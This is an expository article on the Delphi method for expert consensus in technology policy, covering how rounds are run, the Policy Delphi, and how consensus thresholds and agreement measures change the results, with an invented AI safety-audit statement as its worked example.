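# The Delphi method for expert consensus on technology policy: rounds, agreement thresholds and comparison with open discussion

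## How a Delphi survey on policy statements is run

The Delphi method is a way of collecting the judgements of a group of experts, called the panel, without having them meet. The organisers send every panellist the same questionnaire, then send back an anonymous summary of how the whole group answered and why. The panellists then answer again. Each pass of the questionnaire is called a round. In technology policy, the questionnaire usually consists of single-sentence statements, such as proposed rules, which the panellists rate on a fixed scale.

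Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, devised the method in the early 1950s for military questions, but its use has since spread well beyond them. *The Delphi Method*, Gordon's handbook chapter for the Millennium Project, a futures-research group, reports a 2008 search of a large journal database that found 105 publications on Delphi studies, with far more in the health sciences than in any other field. In one of these studies, 28 back-pain researchers from 12 countries worked out standard definitions of low back pain. Policy statements differ from definitions and forecasts because two panellists can accept all the same facts and still rate a policy statement differently if they want different things. This difference matters at every step described below.

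### From bomb targets to policy options

According to *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), Dalkey and his RAND colleague Olaf Helmer began in 1953 to question experts repeatedly, giving them controlled information about the group's answers between rounds. They asked seven experts to estimate, from the viewpoint of a Soviet planner, how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Four were economists; the others were a physical vulnerability specialist, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and their last from 167 to 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The work stayed secret for ten years, until Dalkey and Helmer published it in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), which gave the aim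 as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

Asking people was partly a fallback. In *The Delphi Method*, an early collection of papers on the technique, Linstone and Turoff (1975) point out that the alternative was a long and costly search for data, followed by computer models almost too large for the machines of the day. Even then, guesses about Soviet intentions would have dominated the models' output.

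*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), a study of technology, made the method known outside the defence world. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire; just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart. Most questions asked for a date by which some development had an even chance of happening. In an exercise closer to a policy survey, the automation panel also proposed ten measures against unemployment caused by machines and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and likelihood of adoption. The three ratings mostly rose and fell together, but the panel thought a working week one-fifth shorter was fairly likely and was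 lukewarm about its desirability.

Murray Turoff, a physicist who worked as an analyst in the Executive Office of the US President, designed what he called a Policy Delphi in 1969 and published an account of it in 1970. Earlier surveys had mostly put technical questions to like-minded experts and looked for a consensus. Turoff wanted the strongest opposing views on a policy question, set out so that a decision-maker could compare them. His design has its own section below because its aim differs, but the procedure is largely the same as in earlier surveys.

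### Four features, and the faults of meetings

Computer Sciences Corporation's *Study Plan to Identify Long Term National Telecommunications Needs and Priorities* (1974), a handbook written for NASA, names four distinctive features of the method: anonymity, repetition, controlled feedback and statistical summary, each of which addresses a complaint about committees.

Panellists answer anonymously, in private and in writing, so that nobody can sway the group by talking the most. In *Delphi*, Dalkey (1967) drew on psychological research in which the person who spoke most swayed the group's opinion, but success in swaying it had no significant correlation with competence on the question.

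People in a meeting are reluctant to abandon a position they have taken in front of their peers, and some will not take one until they see which way the majority is heading. Turoff lists both problems, along with the difficulty of contradicting a superior. In a Delphi survey, panellists answer before seeing the group's answers, and because the questions are repeated, they can change their minds in the next round without anyone noticing.

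Panellists communicate only through the organisers, who send them a summary of the panel's ratings and rationales, the written reasons for those ratings. The organisers use this controlled feedback to try to reduce what Dalkey called noise, the irrelevant or repetitive talk that obscures useful remarks.

The statistical summary is meant to relieve the pressure to compromise. Unlike a committee, which generally has to agree on a text, a panel doesn't need to agree, because its result is calculated from the individual answers in the last round. This result is either the median (the middle answer when all are lined up in order) or the share of panellists who agree. The organisers usually also report the spread, often as the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the answers. Dalkey considered it normal for some spread to remain in the last round.

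Delphi only partly removes social pressure. Gordon and Helmer conceded that feedback on the group's views exerts a "milder form of anonymous social pressure". The usual procedure adds to this pressure. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967, the same Olaf Helmer under his full surname) describes how the organisers invite panellists whose answers fall outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider them. Only these panellists have to write a defence or change their answers, so those who are short of time have a reason to move towards the group regardless of the arguments.

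It is hard to say why answers converge between rounds. Dalkey named three causes that were clearly at work (social pressure, rethinking the problem and new information from the feedback) but could not tell how much each contributed. One RAND exercise suggests that rethinking may contribute a lot. The experimenters gave 23 people feedback between two rounds of twenty factual questions, and only asked a control group of 11 to think again, without showing them even their own earlier answers. On all but two questions, the control group's answers converged about as much as those of the group given feedback.

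Practice varies on how anonymous the panel should be. Gordon describes the original requirement as one under which no panellist knew who else was taking part. Computer Sciences Corporation allowed panellists to know one another's identities, or at least backgrounds, as long as nobody could connect a person with an answer. Turoff recommended describing the mix of backgrounds in the letter of invitation, or even listing the names, because busy people make an effort only if they believe they are among peers. But he also wanted a procedure that prevented the organisers themselves from matching answers to names. This is hard to reconcile with his advice to show each panellist their own earlier vote, but putting code numbers on the questionnaires would satisfy both if someone other than the organisers held the list of names.

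### From the invitation to the last round

The organisers of a Delphi survey choose participants by name for their knowledge of the subject, not to represent a wider population as a pollster would. This choice probably affects the result more than any later decision they make. Gordon describes the common ways of finding candidates and the limits of each. A literature search misses experts who do not publish, institutions recommend people they already know, and a chain in which each expert names others can end up inside a clique. He suggests a grid with the skills the study needs along one side and the candidates along the other, to show any gaps.

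A policy panel needs more than a full range of skills, because people with the same skill can work for opposing interests. Turoff wants informed people from the many sides of the issue, plus a couple of lateral thinkers and devil's advocates. If people from AI companies held fifteen of the twenty seats on one AI regulation panel, and people from groups that campaign for stricter rules held fifteen of twenty on another, the two panels could reach opposite results even if the organisers ran every later step impeccably. Gordon writes that a panel's answers represent that panel and do not predict what even another Delphi panel would say.

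Most panels have 15 to 35 members by his count. He expects 35 to 75 per cent of those invited to accept, and 40 to 75 per cent of participants to return a questionnaire. At those rates, getting twenty completed questionnaires takes 36 to 143 invitations. He advises against form letters and says the invitation should state the number of rounds or the time involved. Linstone and Turoff think organisers should treat panellists as consultants and pay them accordingly, unless the work is part of their job. Gordon and Helmer suggested some form of contract because membership fluctuated in all their panels.

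Organisers next draw up the statements, either from existing literature and proposals or from an open round in which panellists write their own. Gordon and Helmer's science panel began with an open question about inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and the organisers condensed the replies into 49 items. Gordon later recommended putting the open question to a separate group of about ten people and building the first full questionnaire from their answers. An open start adds a round and produces a lot of prose, while a closed start is quicker but leads panellists to see the problem as the organisers do. Linstone and Turoff's list of reasons why Delphi studies fail begins with organisers imposing their own preconceptions by over-specifying the structure. Organisers usually compromise by supplying the obvious options and leaving room for additions.

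The steps below follow an invented example in which the organisers of an AI policy survey with a panel of 20 draft this statement: "Developers of the most capable AI models should have to pass an independent safety audit before release."

The statement combines several decisions: that the audit is compulsory, that a model can fail it, that it comes before release, and that someone independent does it. Turoff warns against compound statements because a panellist who rejects one part cannot accept the rest. He would split any "A and B" statement in two, but he allows "if A, then B". He also recommends a trial run on colleagues who did not help design the survey, because they will very probably find wording that confuses them. Gordon has the small advisory group fill in the whole questionnaire for the same purpose. Suppose the trial readers in the invented survey all happen to understand "independent"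 in the same way, and the statement goes out unchanged.

In round one, 11 of the 20 panellists (55 per cent) agree with the statement. The organisers then read the panellists' rationales and find that the panel has interpreted "independent" in two ways. Some take it to mean any outside firm, including one that the developer hires and pays, while others take it to mean an auditor with no financial tie to the developer. The 11 who agree are therefore not all agreeing to the same policy.

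Summarising comments like these takes a lot of work and gives the organisers much of their power. Turoff found that even after the organisers have shortened the comments and removed duplicates, the second questionnaire of a Policy Delphi is typically five to ten times as long as the first. In a 1968 survey of national priorities for a business research body, the organisers left the comments of their distinguished panel uncut, and Turoff found the result painful to read. Gordon rewrites the reasons for extreme opinions so that each carries equal weight. This removes the rhetoric, but it also gives one panellist's reason the same weight as a reason shared by nine, unless the summary includes the count. Turoff wants at least two people on the organising team to check each other's work, ideally one who knows the subject but has no fixed position on it and one who can edit.

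The organisers also decide which statements go forward. In the 1964 study, Gordon and Helmer judged that 10 of the 49 items on the science panel's list had reached a reasonable consensus. They used their own discretion to pick 17 of the other 39 for further questions and dropped the remaining 22. In a policy survey, a government may most need to hear the arguments about a statement that was dropped for lack of agreement.

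In the invented survey, the organisers reword the audit statement: "Before release, developers of the most capable AI models should have to pass a safety audit by an auditor whom a public authority appoints and the developer does not pay." They send it out with the distribution of first-round ratings and a summary of the reasons on both sides. In the last round, 15 of the 20 participants (75 per cent) agree.

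The rise from 55 to 75 per cent does not by itself show that support for independent audits grew, because the two figures are for differently worded statements. Four panellists may have wanted a publicly appointed auditor all along and rated the first version low because they thought it allowed a firm paid by the developer. In that case nobody changed their mind. Alternatively, four may have opposed compulsory audits until the written reasons persuaded them, or four may have moved towards the majority after seeing that they were in the minority. A mixture is also possible, in which three people left the majority and seven joined it. Each of these would produce 15 out of 20, and because panellists received the new wording and the written reasons together, the totals cannot separate their effects. The organisers also chose which meaning of "independent" to write into the new version, and the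 other might have scored higher or lower.

Gordon and Helmer's automation panel at first gave widely scattered dates for a loosely worded item about machine intelligence, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". The organisers changed the item to a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the middle half of the answers then ran from 1985 to 2025. After they added a note defining "comprehends" by the machine's behaviour, the range narrowed further, to between 1984 and 2000. The new wording very likely caused much of the narrowing, but the panel's membership was also changing, its members were seeing feedback, and Gordon and Helmer found no general pattern of success from rewording items. For two of the science panel's items, they said they could "merely conjecture" that sharper wording had narrowed the answers.

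Turoff found that votes on policy items are very sensitive to wording, and he recommends that when panellists propose a change of wording, the organisers enter the new version as a new item. If the invented panel had rated both versions in the last round, and the original had stayed at 11 while the new one reached 15, the increase would be mostly due to the wording. A rise in both would suggest persuasion, pressure or second thoughts. The comparison is imperfect, since by then everyone has read about the two meanings of "independent", but it adds only one line to the questionnaire.

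Organisers can decide when to stop a Delphi survey in three ways. They can fix the number of rounds at the start, stop once enough statements pass a consensus threshold (the rule for counting a statement as agreed), or stop once ratings are stable, meaning that they hardly change from one round to the next, whether or not the panel agrees. According to Turoff, a full Policy Delphi needs five rounds, though most organisers use three or four by doing more of the preparation themselves. As a result, ideas that panellists raise late get less scrutiny than those the organisers supplied.

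Organisers who stop as soon as the agreement figures look good can miss arguments and disagreements that emerge in later rounds. Turoff noticed that panellists with strong views tend to treat early opposition as ignorance that a short comment will clear up. They begin to argue carefully only in the third round, when the opposition persists. He also saw panels start in agreement and end in disagreement, as members discovered that the question was harder than they had thought.

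Attrition, the loss of panellists between rounds, can by itself produce agreement. If four of the nine panellists who did not support the audit statement had quit after round one, support would have been 11 out of 16, or 69 per cent, with no new supporters. Linstone and Turoff describe how discouraged dissenters drop out when organisers leave a disagreement unexplored, which creates an artificial consensus. Publishing who left and how they had voted would expose such a false consensus.

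Computer Sciences Corporation concluded that organisers can design questions to cope with experts' biases but find their own harder to control. Turoff was less worried, arguing that panellists notice when an organiser slants an exercise and are furious about it. Their scrutiny is an effective check on an organiser who deletes a panellist's own comment. It is less effective against a one-sided choice of panel or a quietly dropped statement, because no single panellist can see the whole exercise.

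### Why one rating is not enough

A single agreement scale does not show why a panellist does not agree with a policy statement. One panellist may think a proposed audit is a bad idea, while another thinks it is a good idea but impossible to carry out because there are too few qualified auditors. They would give a government different advice, but their ratings could be identical. Turoff therefore regarded four scales as the minimum, two for the policy options and two for the arguments that panellists make about them.

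| Scale | What panellists rate | Answers, from highest to lowest | Meaning of the highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability | Policy options | Very desirable, desirable, undesirable, very undesirable | Extremely beneficial, and justified on its own merit |
| Feasibility | Policy options | Definitely feasible, possibly feasible, possibly unfeasible, definitely unfeasible | No obstacle in the way, whether technical, political or in public opinion |
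| Importance | Issues and arguments | Very important, important, slightly important, unimportant | A first-order priority that the panel must deal with |
| Confidence | Arguments and claimed facts | Certain, reliable, risky, unreliable | Little risk of being wrong, so that most conclusions drawn from it will hold |

He defined every answer so that everyone would understand terms such as "important" and "very important" in roughly the same way. A merely "desirable" option, for example, is one justified as a by-product of other measures or in conjunction with them. A panellist who favours audits only as part of a wider licensing scheme would tick that box, and a reader of the results could learn that support for audits may depend on other measures.

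The scales are most useful when an option's ratings on them differ. Panels usually rate a good number of options as desirable but unfeasible, or feasible but undesirable, and Turoff found that these provoke the most discussion and sometimes lead to new options. If the invented panel thought publicly appointed audits desirable but unfeasible, somebody might propose training auditors first. Separate scales are also useful for arguments. A panellist may consider "Audits would delay releases by a year" false but still important, because many legislators believe it.

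A survey in San Mateo County, California, left out the extra scales and the reasons behind them. About 80 residents rated options for the county's government on a single seven-point scale of agreement. According to Turoff, the survey produced some new options and showed where people agreed, but the organisers had not explored why people disagreed and so could not deal with the disagreement.

The rating scales have drawbacks. Turoff thought it unwise to ask for more than two ratings of any one item. His feasibility scale also combines obstacles that a policy-maker would want to separate. For example, an audit rated "possibly feasible" might need better testing methods or more support in parliament. He deliberately left out a neutral answer to make panellists think the matter through, though they could always choose "no judgment". This upset people who saw consensus as the only valid aim of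 a Delphi. It also affects the measured level of agreement, because panellists who would have chosen the neutral answer must pick a side or be left out of the count. Surveys with and without a neutral answer will therefore produce different levels of agreement from the same opinions.

### Two aims: a consensus or a map of the dispute

In a Delphi survey that seeks consensus, the organisers stop asking about a statement once the panel agrees on it. They repeat disputed statements in later rounds until the answers converge, they drop the statement, or no rounds remain. This makes sense if the question has a factual answer or if a profession needs one shared definition.

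Turoff argued that policy issues are different because they have "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". An engineer can estimate what an audit would cost, but an engineer who judges whether it is worth the cost becomes an advocate for efficiency, competing with advocates for other interests. A Policy Delphi therefore has six phases, in which the panel and organisers formulate the issue, list the options, take initial positions, bring out the reasons for disagreement, evaluate those reasons, and rate the options again in light of them. Ten to fifty people might take part. The results give a small committee or a decision-maker all the options and the best case for and against each. Turoff denied that the survey could replace the committee or make the decision.

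In 1970, the US Office of Emergency Preparedness and RAND ran an early survey of this kind on civil defence. The organisers knew their panel was divided. They had panellists circle "should" or "should not" on some items and asked for the strongest arguments on the various sides of an issue. The first round had about seventy items, and the panel sent back about eight times as much material as it had received.

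A Policy Delphi needs a measure of division rather than agreement. Turoff describes one from Jerry Schneider, a planner who used the method on highways around Seattle. For each option, it adds up the differences between the average ratings of every pair of subgroups, ignoring the signs. For example, if company staff give the audit an average of 3.5 on a four-point scale where 1 is best, academics 2.0 and civil servants 1.5, the differences are 1.5, 2.0 and 0.5, and the total is 4.0. An option that all three groups rated 2.3 would score zero, although its average over the groups is about the same. Ranking options by this total shows which ones divide the subgroups most.

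It is harder to find out why panellists disagree. Turoff wanted the design to distinguish those who disagree because they are uncertain about consequences from those who disagree because their interests differ, but he was not sure it always could, since people are not fully aware of their own motives. More evidence might settle the first kind of disagreement but will not settle the second. Agreement also needs careful interpretation. If forecasters who know a field agree on a date, their agreement is offered as evidence about the date. If advocates from opposing camps agree that audits should be compulsory, this shows that a coalition is possible, but not that compulsory audits would work.

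### Delphi without rounds

The questionnaires of the 1964 study took most of a year, and the study attributed some of the drop-outs to this slow pace. Computers soon offered a way to shorten the process. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, expected that within a few years each expert could have a console, with a computer working out the group's response and returning it. By 1975 Linstone and Turoff described a "real-time Delphi" in which a computer did most of the organisers' summarising.

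Gordon describes a version, developed by the Millennium Project, that runs on a website. Panellists enter a rating and a reason, and immediately see the group's average and the reasons others have given. There is no second round. Panellists can return to their earlier answers and change them as often as they like until the organisers close the survey. They remain anonymous and still get feedback, the two elements Gordon considers essential to any Delphi. People in different time zones can take part whenever it suits them.

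A real-time survey is faster but loses the pause in which organisers read, sort and rewrite. Linstone and Turoff noted that organisers of a real-time survey must settle its structure in advance, while those who work in rounds can adjust it to the panel's responses. Comments on the audit statement would still have revealed the two readings of "independent", but with no break in which to repair the sentence, the organisers would have had to keep it or add a second version while the survey was running. However, every rating would refer to the same words, so a rise from 11 to 15 could not result from a change in wording. Timing also becomes a new source of difference, because the first panellist to log on sees no other opinions while the last sees nineteen, and some never return to read what was added after they responded.

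## How agreement is measured and how the threshold changes the result

In the previous section's invented survey, 15 of 20 panellists ended up agreeing that the most capable AI models should have to pass an independent safety audit before release. Whether this counts as a consensus depends on the rule the organisers choose. Suppose the panellists rated the statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral. In the last round, one gave it a 1, one a 2, three a 3, eleven a 4 and four a 5. These ratings meet some common rules for consensus and fail others.

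### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of panellists whose ratings fall in the part of the scale that the organisers count as agreement, here 4 and 5:

percentage agreement = 100 × (number of ratings of 4 or 5) ÷ (number of ratings)

For the audit statement this is 100 × 15 ÷ 20, or 75 per cent. The measure is easy to explain, but it ignores the difference between a 4 and a 5, and between mild doubt and outright rejection. It also depends on which ratings are included in the denominator. If the organisers treated the three 3s as "no opinion" and left them out, agreement would be 15 out of 17, or 88 per cent.

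Other rules use the median and the interquartile range. The tenth and eleventh of the twenty ratings are both 4, so the median is 4. The interquartile range is the distance between the upper and lower quartiles, the points that cut off the top and bottom quarters of the ratings. The upper quartile is 4, and the lower quartile falls between the fifth rating, a 3, and the sixth, a 4. Statistical programs calculate the lower quartile differently, so the range is between 0.25 and 0.75, which passes a rule that allows a range of up to 1. But the range can be narrow even when nobody supports the statement. If all twenty panellists had answered 3, it would be zero, and none of them would have agreed. Organisers who use this measure therefore need a second condition, such as a median of at least 4.

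A third measure counts the ratings close to the median:

share within one point = 100 × (ratings from median − 1 to median + 1) ÷ (number of ratings)

For the audit statement these are the 3s, 4s and 5s, which make up 90 per cent. That figure includes three people who declined to support the statement. It also covers three of the five points on the scale, so random answers would put about 60 per cent of the panel in the same range. Only 55 per cent of the ratings lie exactly on the median, so the statement fails a rule that requires more than 60 per cent there. Organisers can also combine two conditions, as in the 272-expert study on AI described later.

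| Rule | Audit statement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% rate it 4 or 5 | 75% | Passes |
| At least 75% rate it 4 or 5 | 75% | Passes |
| At least 80% rate it 4 or 5 | 75% | Fails |
| Interquartile range of 1 or less | 0.25 to 0.75 | Passes |
| At least 80% within one point of the median | 90% | Passes |
| More than 60% exactly on the median | 55% | Fails |

Another way to measure agreement is to count the pairs of panellists who gave the same rating. Twenty panellists form 190 pairs. The eleven 4s give 55 matching pairs, the four 5s give 6 and the three 3s give 3, so pairwise agreement is 64 out of 190, or 34 per cent.

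Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated three-round technology surveys on a ten-point scale to test what affects such measures. Their simulated experts began with random answers and then moved towards the average of the nearest cluster of opinion. Raising the tendency to conform from none to complete changed pairwise agreement by 0.48 on its scale from 0 to 1, but changed the interquartile range by only 0.08 of its possible width. Varying the panel size from 6 to 50 experts hardly affected pairwise agreement but changed the interquartile range by 0.40 of its possible width, or about 3.6 points. Real experts don't start from random answers, so these effects may differ in size on real panels. It still seems unwise to borrow a limit on the interquartile range from a study with a much larger panel. High pairwise agreement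 may also partly reflect pressure to conform, which the next section discusses.

Surveys that ask panellists to rank options need a different measure, usually Kendall's W. If m panellists rank n options, the organisers add up the ranks each option received. S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, and

W = 12S ÷ (m²(n³ − n))

W runs from 0, when the panellists share no common order, to 1, when all their rankings are identical. Suppose four panellists rank audits, licences and incident reports, and the rank totals are 5, 8 and 11. The average is 8, so S is 9 + 0 + 9 = 18, and W is 216 ÷ 384, or 0.56. Identical rankings would give totals of 4, 8 and 12 and a W of 1.

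W measures whether panellists put the options in the same order, not whether they approve of them. *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals* (Girón, Chinchilla and colleagues, 2025) reports a W of 0.073 for three statements that the panel rated in two successive rounds, although at least 83 per cent of the panel agreed with each statement in the final round. Girón and colleagues took the low W as a sign of initial disagreement. It could also mean that most panellists rated all three statements highly, which would leave hardly any common order in their ratings.

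### Consensus and stability

A panel that splits ten to ten in two consecutive rounds is stable but has no consensus, and more rounds would probably not change that. If agreement rises from 55 to 80 per cent between rounds, the panel meets most consensus thresholds, but nobody knows how another round would change that figure.

*An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* describes an item on which the share of the panel that agreed or strongly agreed was 82 per cent in the first round, 100 per cent in the second and 92 per cent in the third. If the organisers had stopped after the second round, they could have reported unanimity. The panel also rated the item's importance. The median rating was 4 in every round, but the standard deviation fell from 2.50 to 1.45 and then rose to 1.78, so ratings can change a good deal while the median stays the same.

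One of several tests of stability uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. *Initial validity and reliability testing of the SGBA-5*, a study in which experts vetted the items of a questionnaire, set a consensus threshold of 75 per cent but also allowed the survey to end if this coefficient changed by less than 0.15 between rounds. The researchers would then report a "stable non-agreement". This category is useful for policy surveys, but the coefficient is an awkward way to identify it because it depends on how the organisers number the scale. The coefficient for the audit statement is 0.26, but the same opinions would have given 0.46 if 1 had meant "strongly agree" and 5 "strongly disagree".

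The same study required a chi-square test to show that answers were stable before an item could count as agreed. This test compares the distribution of answers in two rounds to check whether chance could explain the difference. In a small panel, it can miss large changes. Support for the audit statement rose from 11 to 15 out of 20 between the first and last rounds. Leaving aside the change of wording, that rise gives a chi-square statistic of 1.76 and a p-value of about 0.19, which is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. This result would not prove that answers were stable. The standard version of the test also assumes that different people answered in each round.

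*Workplace Strategies to Reduce Burnout in Veterinary Nurses and Technicians* used a simpler rule, requiring at least 75 per cent endorsement in two consecutive ratings. This reduces the chance that one unusual round determines the result, but an item would still pass if its endorsement fell from 95 to 76 per cent.

If the questionnaires carry code numbers, the most direct method is to count the panellists who changed their answer. In the audit case, seven panellists joined the majority and three left it, so support rose by four votes even though half the panel had changed their answer.

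People normally change some of their ratings even when they have learned nothing new. Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, asked 87 patients awaiting knee replacements to rate the same 19 treatment goals twice, no more than two weeks apart, without feedback. The two answers matched 89 per cent of the time on a three-point scale, 75 per cent on a five-point scale and 68 per cent on a nine-point scale. Experts rating familiar policy questions may be more consistent than patients, but a few changed ratings between rounds are not enough to show that the feedback persuaded anyone.

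### Limits on opposition

At a threshold of 75 per cent, a statement can pass with a quarter of the panel against it. The percentage does not show whether those panellists have mild reservations or think the policy dangerous, so some organisers add a cap on strong disagreement. *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* (Vu Tran Thien, Nguyen Van and colleagues, 2025) required more than 80 per cent of doctors to agree and fewer than 10 per cent to disagree strongly, to avoid declaring consensus against substantial opposition. The last round had 21 panellists, so at least 17 had to agree, and three strong objectors could block an item even if the other 18 were in favour.

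Webbe, Allin and colleagues (2023), in *How to reach agreement*, describe a widely used rule for scales from 1 to 9. At least 70 per cent of each group must give a rating of 7 to 9, and no more than 15 per cent a rating of 1 to 3. *A core set of patient-reported outcomes for population-based cancer survivorship research* added two more conditions, a median of at least 7 and an interquartile range of no more than 2. Only the limit on the interquartile range can make the rule stricter, because the median must be at least 7 whenever 70 per cent of the ratings are.

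Requiring each group to reach the threshold separately matters a great deal for policy, because overall agreement can hide a split between groups. If all fifteen panellists from AI companies support a statement and all five from campaign groups oppose it, overall agreement is still 75 per cent. Webbe and colleagues compared the two ways of counting using ratings from two surveys about newborn babies, in which panellists rated the outcomes that medical trials should measure. When all participants were counted together, 27 of 87 outcomes passed in the first survey and 24 of 114 in the second. Those numbers fell to 18 and 15 when each group had to meet the same 70 and 15 per cent limits on its own. A policy panel that includes opposing interests has even more reason to report each group's results separately.

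### What organisers do in practice

Most of the evidence on consensus rules comes from health research. The arithmetic applies equally to technology policy, but the frequencies may not. In technology forecasting, *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies* (von der Gracht, 2012) reviewed how researchers had measured consensus and dissent since the 1960s. It pointed out that measuring consensus is an important part of the analysis, although consensus is not the aim of the technique.

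Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, examined 287 studies published between 2018 and early 2021. In 81 per cent of them, the organisers defined consensus as percentage agreement. The cut-off was usually 70 per cent (87 studies), 80 per cent (67) or 75 per cent (49), but cut-offs ranged from 40 to 100 per cent. The same cut-off could also be easier or harder to reach, depending on which ratings the organisers counted. In 45 per cent of the studies they added up neighbouring points on the scale, in 14 per cent they counted a single point, and in 12 per cent they did not make clear which ratings they counted. The audit statement would pass at 70 per cent under the first method and fail under the second, because no more than 55 per cent of the panel chose any single rating.

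Of these studies, 36 per cent reported that the organisers had fixed the rule in advance, 3 per cent had set it afterwards, and 61 per cent gave no clear information. Health research as a whole probably does worse, because Schifano and Niederberger included only studies that defined consensus. They excluded 194 of 490 studies because it was unclear how the study defined consensus or whether it was a Delphi survey.

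An earlier review by Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) took a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 98 claimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it, 64 of them in advance. Percentage agreement was the most common definition, used by just 25 studies, and the median threshold was 75 per cent. In the later review, only 36 per cent of studies had an advance rule, but the samples and methods of classification differ, so practice may not have got worse. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* (Niederberger and Spranger, 2020), which summarised twelve reviews covering 883 studies, gives corresponding figures of 43 to 47 per cent from three other reviews.

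Fixing the rule early matters because there are precedents for almost any choice. An organiser who wants the audit statement to pass could cite 49 health studies that used 75 per cent, and one who wants it to fail could cite 67 that used 80 per cent. Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018), in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*, warn that researchers can search the data for a consensus and report it selectively if they have not registered an analysis plan beforehand. Publishing the threshold gives little protection against this if the organisers chose it after seeing the ratings.

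Organisers used stability to decide when to stop in only 9 per cent of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed. They stopped after a set number of rounds in 30 per cent and on reaching consensus in 23 per cent, and did not explain their decision in almost half. Many organisers also drop a statement as soon as it passes, so no one can check whether the agreement would have lasted. If a policy statement passes in the second round, it would be worth asking about it again in the third.

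### The same opinions under different rules

Webbe and colleagues applied nine published definitions of consensus to the final ratings from their two surveys. The number of outcomes that passed ranged from 7 to 39 out of 87 in one survey and from 5 to 44 out of 114 in the other. The strictest definition required 90 per cent of participants to give a high rating. One of the two most lenient required only that every group's median be between 7 and 9, which can happen when barely more than half of each group rates the outcome that highly.

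The order of the outcomes depended much less on the measure. Webbe and colleagues ranked them by mean rating, by median and by the share of high ratings, and the three rankings were very similar, with correlations above 0.9. The rankings matched most closely at the top and least in the middle. If a policy survey finds more support for independent audits than for licensing, that finding would probably hold under a different measure, but the number of proposals that "reached consensus" might change.

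The rating scale also matters. Lange and colleagues had their knee patients rate the 19 goals on three scales. On the three-point scale, they counted only the answer "main goal", on the five-point scale only "very important", and on the nine-point scale the top three points. These are the numbers of goals that passed in the first survey:

| Threshold | Three-point scale | Five-point scale | Nine-point scale |
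|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60% | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Over 70% | 15 | 9 | 16 |
| Over 75% | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| Over 80% | 11 | 1 | 15 |
| Over 90% | 4 | 0 | 11 |

At a 75 per cent threshold, the same patients therefore appeared to agree on either 6 goals or 15, depending on which set of their answers was used. They received no feedback, so this was not a full Delphi survey. That makes the comparison cleaner, because the same people gave all three sets of answers at almost the same time.

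*Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development* (Remus, Smith and Wuytack, 2021) reports a randomised trial within a real Delphi survey about pelvic girdle pain. The 205 participants were randomly assigned to use either a five-point or a nine-point scale for all three rounds. Twice as many outcomes reached agreement on the five-point scale, apparently the reverse of what Lange and colleagues found.

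The results probably differed because the share of the scale that counted as agreement varied. Remus and colleagues counted the top two points of the five-point scale (40 per cent) and the top three of the nine-point scale (33 per cent). Lange and colleagues counted one point of the five-point scale and a third of each of the other two scales. In both studies, more items passed when a larger share of the scale counted. Labels may also have contributed, since choosing "very important" is a stronger commitment than choosing "important". In the trial, each group also received its own feedback and dropped its own low-scoring outcomes after the second round, so an early difference could grow. Organisers should therefore set the scale, its labels and the ratings that count as agreement, as well as the percentage.

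### Small panels and single votes

In a panel of 20, each vote is worth five percentage points, so thresholds of 70, 75 and 80 per cent are each one vote apart. If one of the three neutral panellists changed their rating from 3 to 4, the audit statement would reach 80 per cent. It would then meet a threshold of "at least 80 per cent" but not one of "more than 80 per cent", which the Vietnamese doctors used.

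In a small panel, rounding up to a whole number of votes can raise the effective threshold. Girón and colleagues had 16 panellists in the first round, 11 in the second and 12 in the third. Their nominal threshold of 70 per cent therefore required 12, 8 and 9 votes, or 75, 73 and 75 per cent of the panel.

A British survey of psychologists shows how many statements can fall close to the threshold. McCabe, O'Donald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, recruited 20 panellists to rate 32 statements and set a threshold of 85 per cent in advance. Sixteen statements passed. On the published figures, 19 would have passed at 80 or 75 per cent, 20 at 70 per cent and 26 at 65 per cent. Three statements finished at 82.3 per cent, which matches 14 votes out of 17, so one more supporter would have carried each of them. Six others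 had about 68.4 per cent support after the second round, which matches 13 votes out of 19. Statements with 70 to 85 per cent support went to another round, so each of these six missed it by one vote. McCabe and colleagues reported the percentages for all the failed statements, which lets readers distinguish near misses from clear rejections.

Statisticians express this kind of uncertainty as a confidence interval. The Wilson interval suits small groups. For an observed share p among n people, it is

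(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 20, it runs from about 53 to 89 per cent. If the organisers had drawn the 20 at random from a large population of experts, intervals calculated in this way would include that population's true level of agreement in about 95 of 100 such surveys. This one contains all three popular thresholds and almost reaches an even split. Even 200 randomly chosen experts, 75 per cent of them in favour, would give an interval of about 69 to 80 per cent.

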